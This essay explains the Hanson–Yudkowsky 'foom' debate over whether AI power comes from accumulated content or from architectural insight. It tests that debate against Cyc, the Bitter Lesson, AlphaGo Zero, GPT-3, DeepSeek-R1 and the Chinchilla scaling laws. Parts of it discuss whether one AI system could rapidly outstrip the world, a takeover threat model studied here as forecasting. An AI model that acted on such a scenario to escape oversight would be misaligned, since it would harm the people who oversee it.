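# The Bitter Lesson, the scaling hypothesis and Hanson's distinction between content and architecture

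## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

An AI system's content is what it knows, and its architecture is how it is designed to represent things, learn and reason. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued that the main reason AI programs learned slowly was that they knew so little, and that researchers put too much faith in architecture. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the theory and dangers of advanced AI, thought nearly the opposite. Engineers have since made large language models capable in a way neither man had described, by training a fairly uniform design on ordinary human writing with a great deal of computation.

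The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods into which researchers have built their own knowledge. The scaling hypothesis is that, given a design that scales, larger networks trained on more data with more compute will develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour. Whether either idea supports Hanson or Yudkowsky depends on which of their several claims is being considered.

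A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). Pretraining sets these numbers by having the network predict the next token, a word or part of one, at every point in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run the model. Engineers today often use "architecture" to mean only the layout of the network, but in 2008 the word also covered any deep insight into how learning works.

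### The debate, and why the distinction mattered

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the two men's predictions, notes that in 2006 the institute was openly seeking money to build a self-improving AI. The two men shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and argued there in several dozen posts in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

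Hanson and Yudkowsky debated "foom", a fast, local rise in one AI system's capability, far past everything around it. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, though he later added that his argument would hold equally well if a foom took two years. Hanson could accept very fast growth, but he doubted that it could be local, with one system in one laboratory leaving the rest of the world behind.

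The distinction between content and architecture bore on where such a lead could come from. If a mind's power rests on a handful of design insights, a small team might find the one that everybody else has missed and build it into a machine, which could then find the next few before any rival catches up. If the power rests on a huge stock of particular knowledge that many people have gathered over a long time, the team's machine starts out without that knowledge, its competitors pick up improvements from one another, and a single clever idea doesn't give the team much of a lead. Hanson concluded that if architecture is overrated, "architecture-based fooms" are less plausible.

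### Lenat, Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson took the distinction from Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher whose early work Yudkowsky admired. Lenat's 1976 doctoral program, the Automated Mathematician, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding which ideas to pursue. By combining and varying its concepts, it arrived at the prime numbers, among other things, but then it stopped making discoveries. Lenat concluded that it had used up its heuristics and could not find more. His next program, Eurisko, could also work on its heuristics. Stephen Wolfram's *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* describes it as having at least some heuristics for making new ones. Lenat used Eurisko to help him win a science-fiction fleet-building tournament twice in a row, but the program's improvements to itself also petered out.

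In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that Eurisko had stalled but disagreed about why. Yudkowsky thought it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a space of possible solutions, and was so much worse than a human programmer at improving it that it soon stalled. Hanson agreed with Lenat that it stalled because it knew too little. The evidence then available probably could not have settled this, because Lenat never published Eurisko's source code and other researchers could not remove one part at a time to see which parts were responsible for its results.

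Lenat acted on his own explanation in 1984, when he started Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He aimed to give a computer common sense by writing that knowledge down. His staff entered facts and rules as statements of formal logic, and an inference program chained the statements together to reach conclusions. For example, the statement that Paris is the capital of France has one symbol for Paris, one for France and one for the relation between them. The team first planned to encode a desk encyclopedia, but soon saw that it was more urgent to encode what an encyclopedia leaves out because every reader already knows it, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that after a person-century of work, the system held roughly 100,000 general concepts and about a million handcrafted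 axioms.

The clearest statement of this theory dates from 1993, when Ramanathan Guha and Lenat replied to reviewers of their book on Cyc. Hanson quoted the reply at the end of his main post on the subject. They wrote that if Cyc had a central assumption, it was that content is "the bottleneck or chokepoint" to achieving AI. Work on "empty AIR", their acronym for Architecture, Implementation and Representation, would get a project only so far, and sooner or later someone had to "bite the Content bullet". Accordingly, they changed Cyc's code only when it could not handle something they wanted to enter.

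In 1990 the same two men had suggested that, if Cyc failed, the failure might show whether and how the symbolic approach to AI was flawed. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubted this. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, he wrote that the project might collapse under the difficulty of the task and reveal little about its assumptions. His warning also applies to the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Cyc failed to become generally intelligent after 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, according to Yuxi Liu's obituary of the project, *Cyc*. Its failure is strong evidence against building a mind by typing in logic, but much weaker evidence about whether a mind needs to know a great deal.

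### Hanson's case for Cyc

Hanson published "I Heart Cyc" on 1 December 2008, after Yudkowsky had remarked that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built and that Lenat, its creator, had then wasted his life on Cyc. Hanson began by arguing that anyone who thinks Lenat built the best system so far should take seriously the lesson Lenat believed he had learned from it.

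The lesson was that "architecture is overrated", and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. The plan that followed was for people to code knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to ask good questions, read, and learn for itself, after which it would gather the rest. Hanson also complained that researchers were too comfortable starting every project from scratch, when they should have joined forces on larger shared bases of knowledge.

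Hanson granted that critics disliked much about Cyc, including its logic-like representations, its emphasis on answering questions over acting, and its secrecy. But he thought any project of that size would attract such disputes, and that none of the choices was obviously a serious mistake. He accepted that other architectures might work better, but predicted that if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat supposed, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations, since no other source came close in size, scope and integration. A reader objected at once that Cyc had existed for many years and no large independent project seemed to have done this.

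Hanson went further in the comments under the original post. He argued that Cyc's entries are more structured than English prose and easier to parse, so AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. One reader was unwilling to assume this. Another asked whether people were imagining an AI that skipped the curated databases and went straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, apparently expecting nobody to defend that idea. Language models did later learn from roughly that kind of raw text.

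Yudkowsky replied scathingly that Cyc was "composed almost entirely of fake knowledge". He proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all the English names inside it with random labels and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, because its play doesn't depend on the names. He thought Cyc would lose almost everything except some simple mathematics. A symbol named "Paris" looks like knowledge to a programmer who knows about Paris, but nothing in the program connects the symbol to a city.

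Hanson answered that the test was unfair, because swapping every word a person spoke or heard for a random label would wreck their conversation too. I think a reader of the blog gave a better defence, drawn from code-breaking.

A long enough coded message has only one sensible reading. Similarly, enough connected statements about an unnamed thing (it has pupils of a certain shape, it sits on mats) leave few candidates for what it could be. On that view, the problem with Cyc's symbols was partly that Cyc had too few statements. Another commenter, Marcello, sided with Yudkowsky, using the board game Go as an example. People had written hundreds of books of Go problems that helped human players improve, but nobody had yet written a program that played at strong amateur level. He concluded that the information was easy to get but hard to process.

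### The wider sense of content

Hanson used "content" to mean far more than facts and rules entered by hand. Eight days after defending Cyc, he explained this broader sense in "Two Visions of Heritage". He wrote that we have inherited all the innovations in the design of cells, bodies and human minds, and in the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. He described most of these as "steadily accumulating modular 'content' within our architectures" and said that competition had produced them piece by piece. Architectures also change, in his view, but rarely. He contrasted this with his version of Yudkowsky's story, in which a team of geniuses designs a seed AI that reinvents everything from its architecture and raw data, with little need of human culture. Yudkowsky protested that this did not represent his views "even poorly".

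Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed the subject again in June 2011, in front of an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson compared a mind to New York. Few people would move to a better-planned city in the desert, he argued, because a city's value comes from many people doing many specific things. He said a mind is likewise good because of all the routines, strategies and facts in it. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a definite design that does a definite job.

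When pressed, Hanson broadened his use of the word "content". He agreed that one could fill a human head with much more powerful "stuff", and added, "I will call most of that stuff 'content,' you might call it 'architecture'". He counted improvements as content if they came as a million little pieces, whatever each piece was. This changes the disagreement from one about knowledge versus design to one about many small gains versus a few large ones. It also makes Hanson's position harder to refute, because a thousand small improvements to a learning algorithm would count in its favour. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Cyc, which Lenat had expected to take off once it knew enough. Hanson replied that Cyc evidently didn't know enough yet, and that nobody had ever been clear about how much it would need.

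A few days later Hanson summed up in a post called "Debating Yudkowsky". He now wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general were. He expected few big ones, because studies of innovation find most of the value in many small steps, and older AI researchers tended to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of earlier ones. He also argued that most AI successes come when computing gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture deserved only small credit for the recent ones. He thought future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". He had conceded that Cyc might not hold enough content yet, or that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format.

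### Yudkowsky's case for architecture

Yudkowsky set out his side most compactly in "What I Think, If Not Why", published on 11 December 2008, which lists his positions without arguing for them. For him, a mind's intelligence lay in its ability to learn many different subjects rather than in how much it already knew. He held that intelligence is "mostly about architecture", and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights". His model example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, a diagram of which things influence which others, with probabilities attached. A program can use it to work out how evidence about one thing affects the probabilities of the others.

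He also counted some knowledge as architecture, such as knowing to look for causal structure. So he too used the word broadly, to mean something close to "anything general that helps a system learn".

Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind would need less data and fewer computing operations than a human being. A small pool of programmer-teachers, and later "a huge pool of e-data", would be enough. At Jane Street he described an AI that takes a lot of information off the internet and absorbs it very rapidly, so he plainly expected a machine to learn from what people had written. He thought this material was plentiful and easy to get, but a design that could use it was scarce.

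The arguments Yudkowsky had left out in 2008 came up in the live debate, including one about chimpanzees. Their brains have almost the same areas as ours, and only about five million years of evolution separate the two species, yet no chimpanzee does science. A small difference in design seems to have made an enormous difference in ability. Hanson replied that the important change was probably the ability to pass on culture through language, after which people spent a very long time accumulating things worth passing on. Each man can cite this case as support, since on Hanson's account a change in the animal came first and accumulated content then produced most of the gain in ability.

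Yudkowsky also argued that there was relatively little left to discover. He reasoned that the brain's design cannot be very complicated, because the human genome has only about thirty thousand genes for the whole body. From his reading in cognitive science, he guessed that AI needed "about ten more insights", certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He admitted that this was one of his more intuitive and less quantified judgements.

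The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain in processing power. Yudkowsky suspected that a mind requires less than that. In a December 2008 comment, he wrote that one could probably build a mind of roughly human ability on a desktop computer of the day, or maybe even one from 1996. He reasoned that evolution had not been a very clever designer, and that neurons firing about a hundred times a second must waste a great deal of effort. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". He argued that an AI with a good design would gain a lot from more hardware, but said he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon.

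### Five claims to test

"Content against architecture" covers at least five claims. Some can be true while others are false, and evidence for one of Hanson's claims may refute another of his.

1. A capable AI needs the knowledge that people have accumulated. Hanson held this, and it is the core of the broad sense of content. Yudkowsky expected an AI to use human data but denied that the supply of it was what held AI back.

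2. People must enter that knowledge by hand, at least to begin with. This was Lenat's programme, and Hanson called it a reasonable view in 2008, with more doubt about the content and format by 2011. Yudkowsky rejected it outright: "You can't get knowledge into a computer that way."

3. Machines will be able to use structured knowledge well before they can use raw text. Hanson predicted this in the comments on his Cyc post. Yudkowsky's opinion of Cyc leaves no room for it, since he thought the structured entries were hardly knowledge at all.

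4. A few design insights decide the matter. Yudkowsky held this, with ten as his rough number. Hanson denied it throughout, and it is the claim on which the likelihood of a local foom most depends.

5. A human-level mind needs little computation. Yudkowsky believed so, on what he admitted was a guess. Hanson said less about hardware in 2008, but by 2011 he was crediting it with most of the field's successes and expected future minds to need vast amounts of it.

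## Case histories: systems built with and without human knowledge

Cyc was an extreme attempt to build a capable system out of knowledge that people had typed in. Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He thought AI researchers had been making milder versions of Cyc's mistake for seventy years. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. During a research project, a team's computing power is roughly fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in some of the team's knowledge of the subject. A little later, much more computing power becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the program built on expert knowledge. Sutton thought that search, which tries out many possible courses of action, and learning, which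 adjusts a program from data or experience, could keep improving indefinitely as computing power grew.

"The Bitter Lesson" draws its evidence from four fields. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, with massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, after researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, systems that relied on human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that computed more. Vision researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks have since replaced those programs. They learn what to look for and have only a few general notions built in, such as convolution,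 which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image.

This argument counts against Lenat's plan of entering knowledge by hand and against designs that copy what Sutton called "how we think we think". Sutton believed that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so programmers should stop building in simple schemes for space, objects or symmetry and build in only the methods that can discover such things. That leaves plenty of room for architecture in the broad sense used in 2008, because a better learning algorithm is the sort of general insight Yudkowsky had in mind. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. Yudkowsky's example of knowing to look for causal structure is harder to classify, because it is very general but is also something people know about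 how the world is put together.

### Deep Blue's chess knowledge

Sutton chose his four fields after their results were known. They show that general methods sometimes overtake expert knowledge, but not how often or how long it takes. The scientist Michael Nielsen also disputed the chess case. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, but it scored them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. For instance, it gave a rook about half credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. This rule was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen concluded that Deep Blue was a hybrid of search and expertise.

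Deep Blue passes Yudkowsky's test of scrambling the English names inside a program, but its engineers had put a great deal of human knowledge into it as numbers. A program can therefore pass the test and still depend heavily on content that people entered by hand.

One reply is that Sutton had already granted that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, and that later results in chess supported his view. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a single algorithm that reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) given only the rules. Nielsen accepted this as support for Sutton, but guessed, without evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also complained that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

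Nielsen also quoted Danilo Rezende, a researcher at DeepMind, who thought the lesson applies mainly where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. In some areas of physics, building known symmetries into a network has made nearly hopeless problems solvable. Common sense, Cyc's subject, is far harder to express mathematically than those symmetries.

### AlphaGo Zero and the argument about it

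Go allows a cleaner comparison, because DeepMind built versions of the same program trained with and without human games. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate expert moves and then improved by playing itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games.

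AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network, which takes in the stones on the board and the recent moves and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random parameters, so the program plays at random at first. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have gone well so far. This search usually settles on better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network guides a stronger search in the next round of games.

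For each position, training reduces (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here v is the predicted result, z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), p is the network's list of move probabilities and π is the list the search produces.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same learning algorithm and network design, but it was first trained on human games and used some handcrafted features. The team also trained an identical network purely to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training.

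Architecture, in today's narrow sense, made a large difference too. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games and changed only the layout. Using a residual network, a newer design from image recognition, added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Having one network predict both moves and winners added around 600 more. Earlier programs had also learned Go by playing themselves, including one with a network designed around Go concepts, but had reached only a weak amateur level.

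In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by his institute, MIRI, that AlphaGo Zero was some evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, people's accumulated skills were supposed to hinder rapid gains by an AI. Players had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, but AlphaGo Zero played better than they did without using any of it. One laboratory had built it from a few simple parts, without the market of specialised suppliers that Hanson expected. Go programs had also gone from well below professional level to far above it in about two years, faster than Yudkowsky himself would have predicted. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself.

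Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. He said computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and he welcomed AlphaGo Zero as one more. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, in which the many details matter more than the architecture. When the two men argued about earlier progress in Go, he had also used Overcoming Bias to repeat his point about many small innovations.

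Hanson was right that success at Go is little evidence of broad ability. The rules give the program a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and few jobs provide either. But in 2008 he had said that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and this program started with only the rules and learned the game in three days. His reply relied instead on the complexity of broadly capable systems, and he said that artificial systems of that kind would provide better evidence once they existed.

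### Why predicting text takes more than word statistics

In May 2020, OpenAI announced a broader system, GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of it could also describe GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, off-the-shelf design and a great deal of computation beat all sorts of specialised programs. The part about discarding human knowledge does not apply, because both models learned from human writing.

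In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen tries to explain why such a simple recipe worked. He follows a network as it learns to predict text one character at a time, and gives rough figures for its error in bits. An error of 8 bits is like guessing among 256 equally likely characters, and each one-bit drop halves the number of options.

| What the network has learned | Error in bits per character |
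| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and how often spaces come | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and how plurals and punctuation work | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear near each other | just under 3 |
| Enough word order to produce "Jefferson was President after Washington" | about 2 |
| Consistent pronouns and genre, so that a few sentences sound human | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a human reader | about 0.7 |

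Word statistics produce the large early gains but leave a long list of rare mistakes, each of which barely affects the average error. A network that picks at random between "he" and "she" for a woman called Janelle does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always picks correctly. Other mistakes include calling a character dead ten sentences after describing him as alive, or predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer. To avoid them, the network has to keep track of people, objects, causes and arguments. Branwen concluded that removing the last fraction of a bit of error requires most of what people mean by intelligence.

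He called humans "the cyanobacteria of AI". Cyanobacteria are microbes that filled the early atmosphere with oxygen as a waste product, and many later organisms came to depend on it. People likewise produce huge amounts of writing and video for their own purposes. This material constantly relies on logic, causality and history, so a network that learns to predict it has to learn some of them.

Branwen admitted he had never found this argument convincing by itself. A perfect predictor would need to understand the text, but nobody had shown that a real network would get close. The network might need more text than exists, or use all its capacity to memorise surface facts.

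GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind, mainly because it had an ability OpenAI had not designed into it. If a prompt gives a few worked examples, such as scrambled words with their solutions, and then a new scrambled word, GPT-3 continues the pattern, often correctly, without any change to its parameters. Branwen thought this ability came from the variety of the training text. The internet contains so many slightly different small tasks that a network cannot memorise them all, and it predicts better if it works out the current task from the text so far.

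This result fits neither man's view well. Yudkowsky had expected the ability to learn many things to come from deep insights into design, but in GPT-3 much of that ability came from training a plain design on varied human content. The result supported Hanson's view that content is important, but nobody had entered or organised the content as he recommended.

### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

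Branwen's "strong" scaling hypothesis holds that a single design, applied fairly uniformly to every kind of input, is enough, and that sophisticated behaviour emerges with size because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. Judging from outside the company, he attributed a weak version to DeepMind, in which a general AI needs many modules, rather like the parts of a mammal's brain. Each module improves with scale, but researchers still have to invent it.

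If the strong scaling hypothesis is right, almost no deep insights were still missing in 2020, far fewer than Yudkowsky's ten. The weak scaling hypothesis fits Yudkowsky's view if there are only a few modules and Hanson's if there are hundreds.

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that compares each token directly with the tokens before it. Branwen thought that the transformer's main advantage was efficiency. He thought recurrent networks, an older type that reads text one token at a time, would probably have worked too, though they are much more expensive to train at large sizes. On that view, architecture affects the cost of achieving a given ability more than whether it can be achieved. The distinction may matter less in practice, since a design is of little use if it is too expensive to train.

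In 2020, Branwen wondered whether GPT-3 would start an arms race towards far larger models. These would be trained on video and images as well as text, and would power agents able to do thousands of tasks, including coding. He thought such a race unlikely, but an editor's note from October 2025 in the essay reads "Roughly, yes" in response to his question. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, he also expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because the success of ChatGPT panicked the companies into giving that access.

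In 2022 he thought that networks without the transformer's attention mechanism might catch up, since the differences between designs seemed to disappear at scale. He has since noted that these networks remain "distinctly inferior" and that nobody uses them in practice. He is assessing his own forecast, but the assessment goes against him, and it suggests that scale has not made every design equally good.

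### Whether language models follow the bitter lesson

Sutton and Branwen agreed about computation but not about human knowledge. Sutton wanted machines that can make discoveries as people do, rather than machines with people's discoveries built in. Branwen valued human text because it already contains those discoveries. A language model acquires them by a general learning method, as Sutton recommended, but it depends entirely on what people have written.

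In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. His deeper objection was that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world if it acts. He argued that it has no goal, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong.

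Patel suggested a compromise in which a model gets a reasonable starting point from pretraining on text and then learns by trial and error. Sutton granted that this was possible, but said that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. He was a little softer with Sequoia Capital, calling language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson and saying there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge in itself.

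Most of Sutton's cases concern knowledge that programmers wrote in by hand, so they may be a poor guide to knowledge that a network learns from text. AlphaGo is a closer precedent because it learned from human games. A version trained without those games overtook it in under two years, but that version could practise in an exact simulator built from the rules of Go, and nobody has one as exact for medicine or politics.

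David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton acknowledged in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that reinforcement learning had mastered closed problems with clear rewards but had not done the same for open-ended ones. Human data then gave AI systems a far wider range of abilities, they wrote, but they thought that in moving to human data the field had lost a machine's ability to discover its own knowledge. They also argued that an AI trained only on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and that people got past such ideas by testing them against the world.

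"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives AlphaProof as its main example of the way forward. AlphaProof was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Human proofs made up about a thousandth of the total, but AlphaProof still started from them.

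### Trial and error on top of human text

DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes close to a direct test of Patel's compromise. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it took a model pretrained on text and improved the model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, without showing it any worked human solutions. The team suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could find.

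For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program gave each answer a reward, r, for a correct final result and for following the required format. The program then gave each answer a score of (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training made answers with positive scores more probable and the rest less probable. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its answers grew longer and it rechecked its work more often.

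*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, treats this as proof that pretraining and reinforcement learning are enough for strong reasoning.

The pretraining was essential, though. Under the scoring formula, if all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. An untrained network would almost never produce a correct answer by chance, whereas the pretrained model already solved about one competition problem in six. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one side wins every game of Go, however badly both play. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes, DeepSeek applied the reinforcement learning to an existing base model, so the result cannot show what trial and error would achieve without human text.

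Sutton would probably not count this as a success for language models in general. He told Patel that mathematics is closer to planning from known assumptions, while the physical world has to be learned from experience. R1-Zero was weak outside the subjects it had practised, including writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make R1, the version meant for wider use, DeepSeek-AI added thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, and then trained the model further on human preferences.

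## Scaling laws and controlled comparisons

GPT-3 differed from the language programs of 2008 in its design, size and training text, so we can't tell from its success how much each contributed. Scaling laws are one attempt to separate these factors. They are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from its number of parameters, training tokens and compute.

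### The 2020 scaling laws

The scaling laws that guided many of the large models after GPT-2 came mainly from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that store the vocabulary. They also varied the shape of the network and the amount of training text, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up.

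"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that loss followed power laws. When text and compute were plentiful, the loss was roughly (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N cut the loss by about 5% whether the network was small or large. Doubling the text cut it by about 6% when text was the limit, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. Branwen drew on these curves in his 2020 essay.

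The shape of the network mattered very little. With the number of parameters held fixed, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The kind of network mattered more. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading recurrent design before the transformer, on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, where good predictions depend on more of the earlier text.

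Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to train larger networks. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many laboratories did roughly this. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

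### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a network about three times larger on about three times as much text.

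They gave two main reasons for the disagreement. First, most of the earlier networks were very small, and trends among small networks did not continue exactly among larger ones. Second, the earlier team had used one learning-rate schedule for every run. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and it normally shrinks towards the end of training. A loss measured partway through a long run, while the adjustments are still large, is higher than the loss of a shorter run planned to end at that point. The earlier measurements therefore made short runs look less effective than they were.

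In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed a compute budget and trained networks of many sizes within it, giving the larger networks less text. The loss was high for very small and very large networks and lowest somewhere between. They repeated this for nine budgets and tracked how the best size changed with the budget. The other two methods gave similar answers, and so did repeating this one on a different web collection and on computer code.

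Their third method fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite text. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

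DeepMind already had a large model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues spent the same compute on Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. The formula gives these predictions (rounded, so the columns may not add up exactly):

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
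| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from finite size (A/N^α) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from finite text (B/D^β) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the network raised the loss by 0.03, but the extra text lowered it by 0.09. These losses use natural logarithms, so a loss of 1.99 is like guessing among 7.3 equally likely tokens, and 1.94 is like guessing among 6.9. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%.

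The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla also had a slightly different training algorithm, tokenizer and mix of data sources, and the team could afford only two runs of that size.

### The corrected constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants were also wrong. They recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, then fitted the formula again. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the other two methods also gave about 20. One cause was that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, a difference that matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, which a lead author of the original work confirmed.

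The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They give a predicted loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, half the original gap. They also imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice still holds.

The correction makes text appear to have been less scarce. With the published constants, even an infinitely large network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. With the corrected constants, its loss would be 1.95, lower than Chinchilla's 1.97. Gopher still had too little text for its size, but a bigger network could have made up for more of the shortage than the original fit suggested.

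*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, without counting the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers now often train small models on far more text than this ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

### What the formula cannot settle

In the Chinchilla scaling law, N is the size of the network and D is the number of tokens. Every network in the fit had essentially the same design, so N does not measure architecture. D does not measure content either, since a thousand tokens of a physics textbook count the same as a thousand tokens of copied advertising. The fit therefore does not show that content matters more than architecture.

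A different design could change A or α, and different text could change all five constants. Losses on different text collections can't be compared directly, because repetitive text is easier to predict than varied text. The formula therefore supports the claim that more text of the same kind helps, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky denied. It can't show whether a better design would help more than better text.

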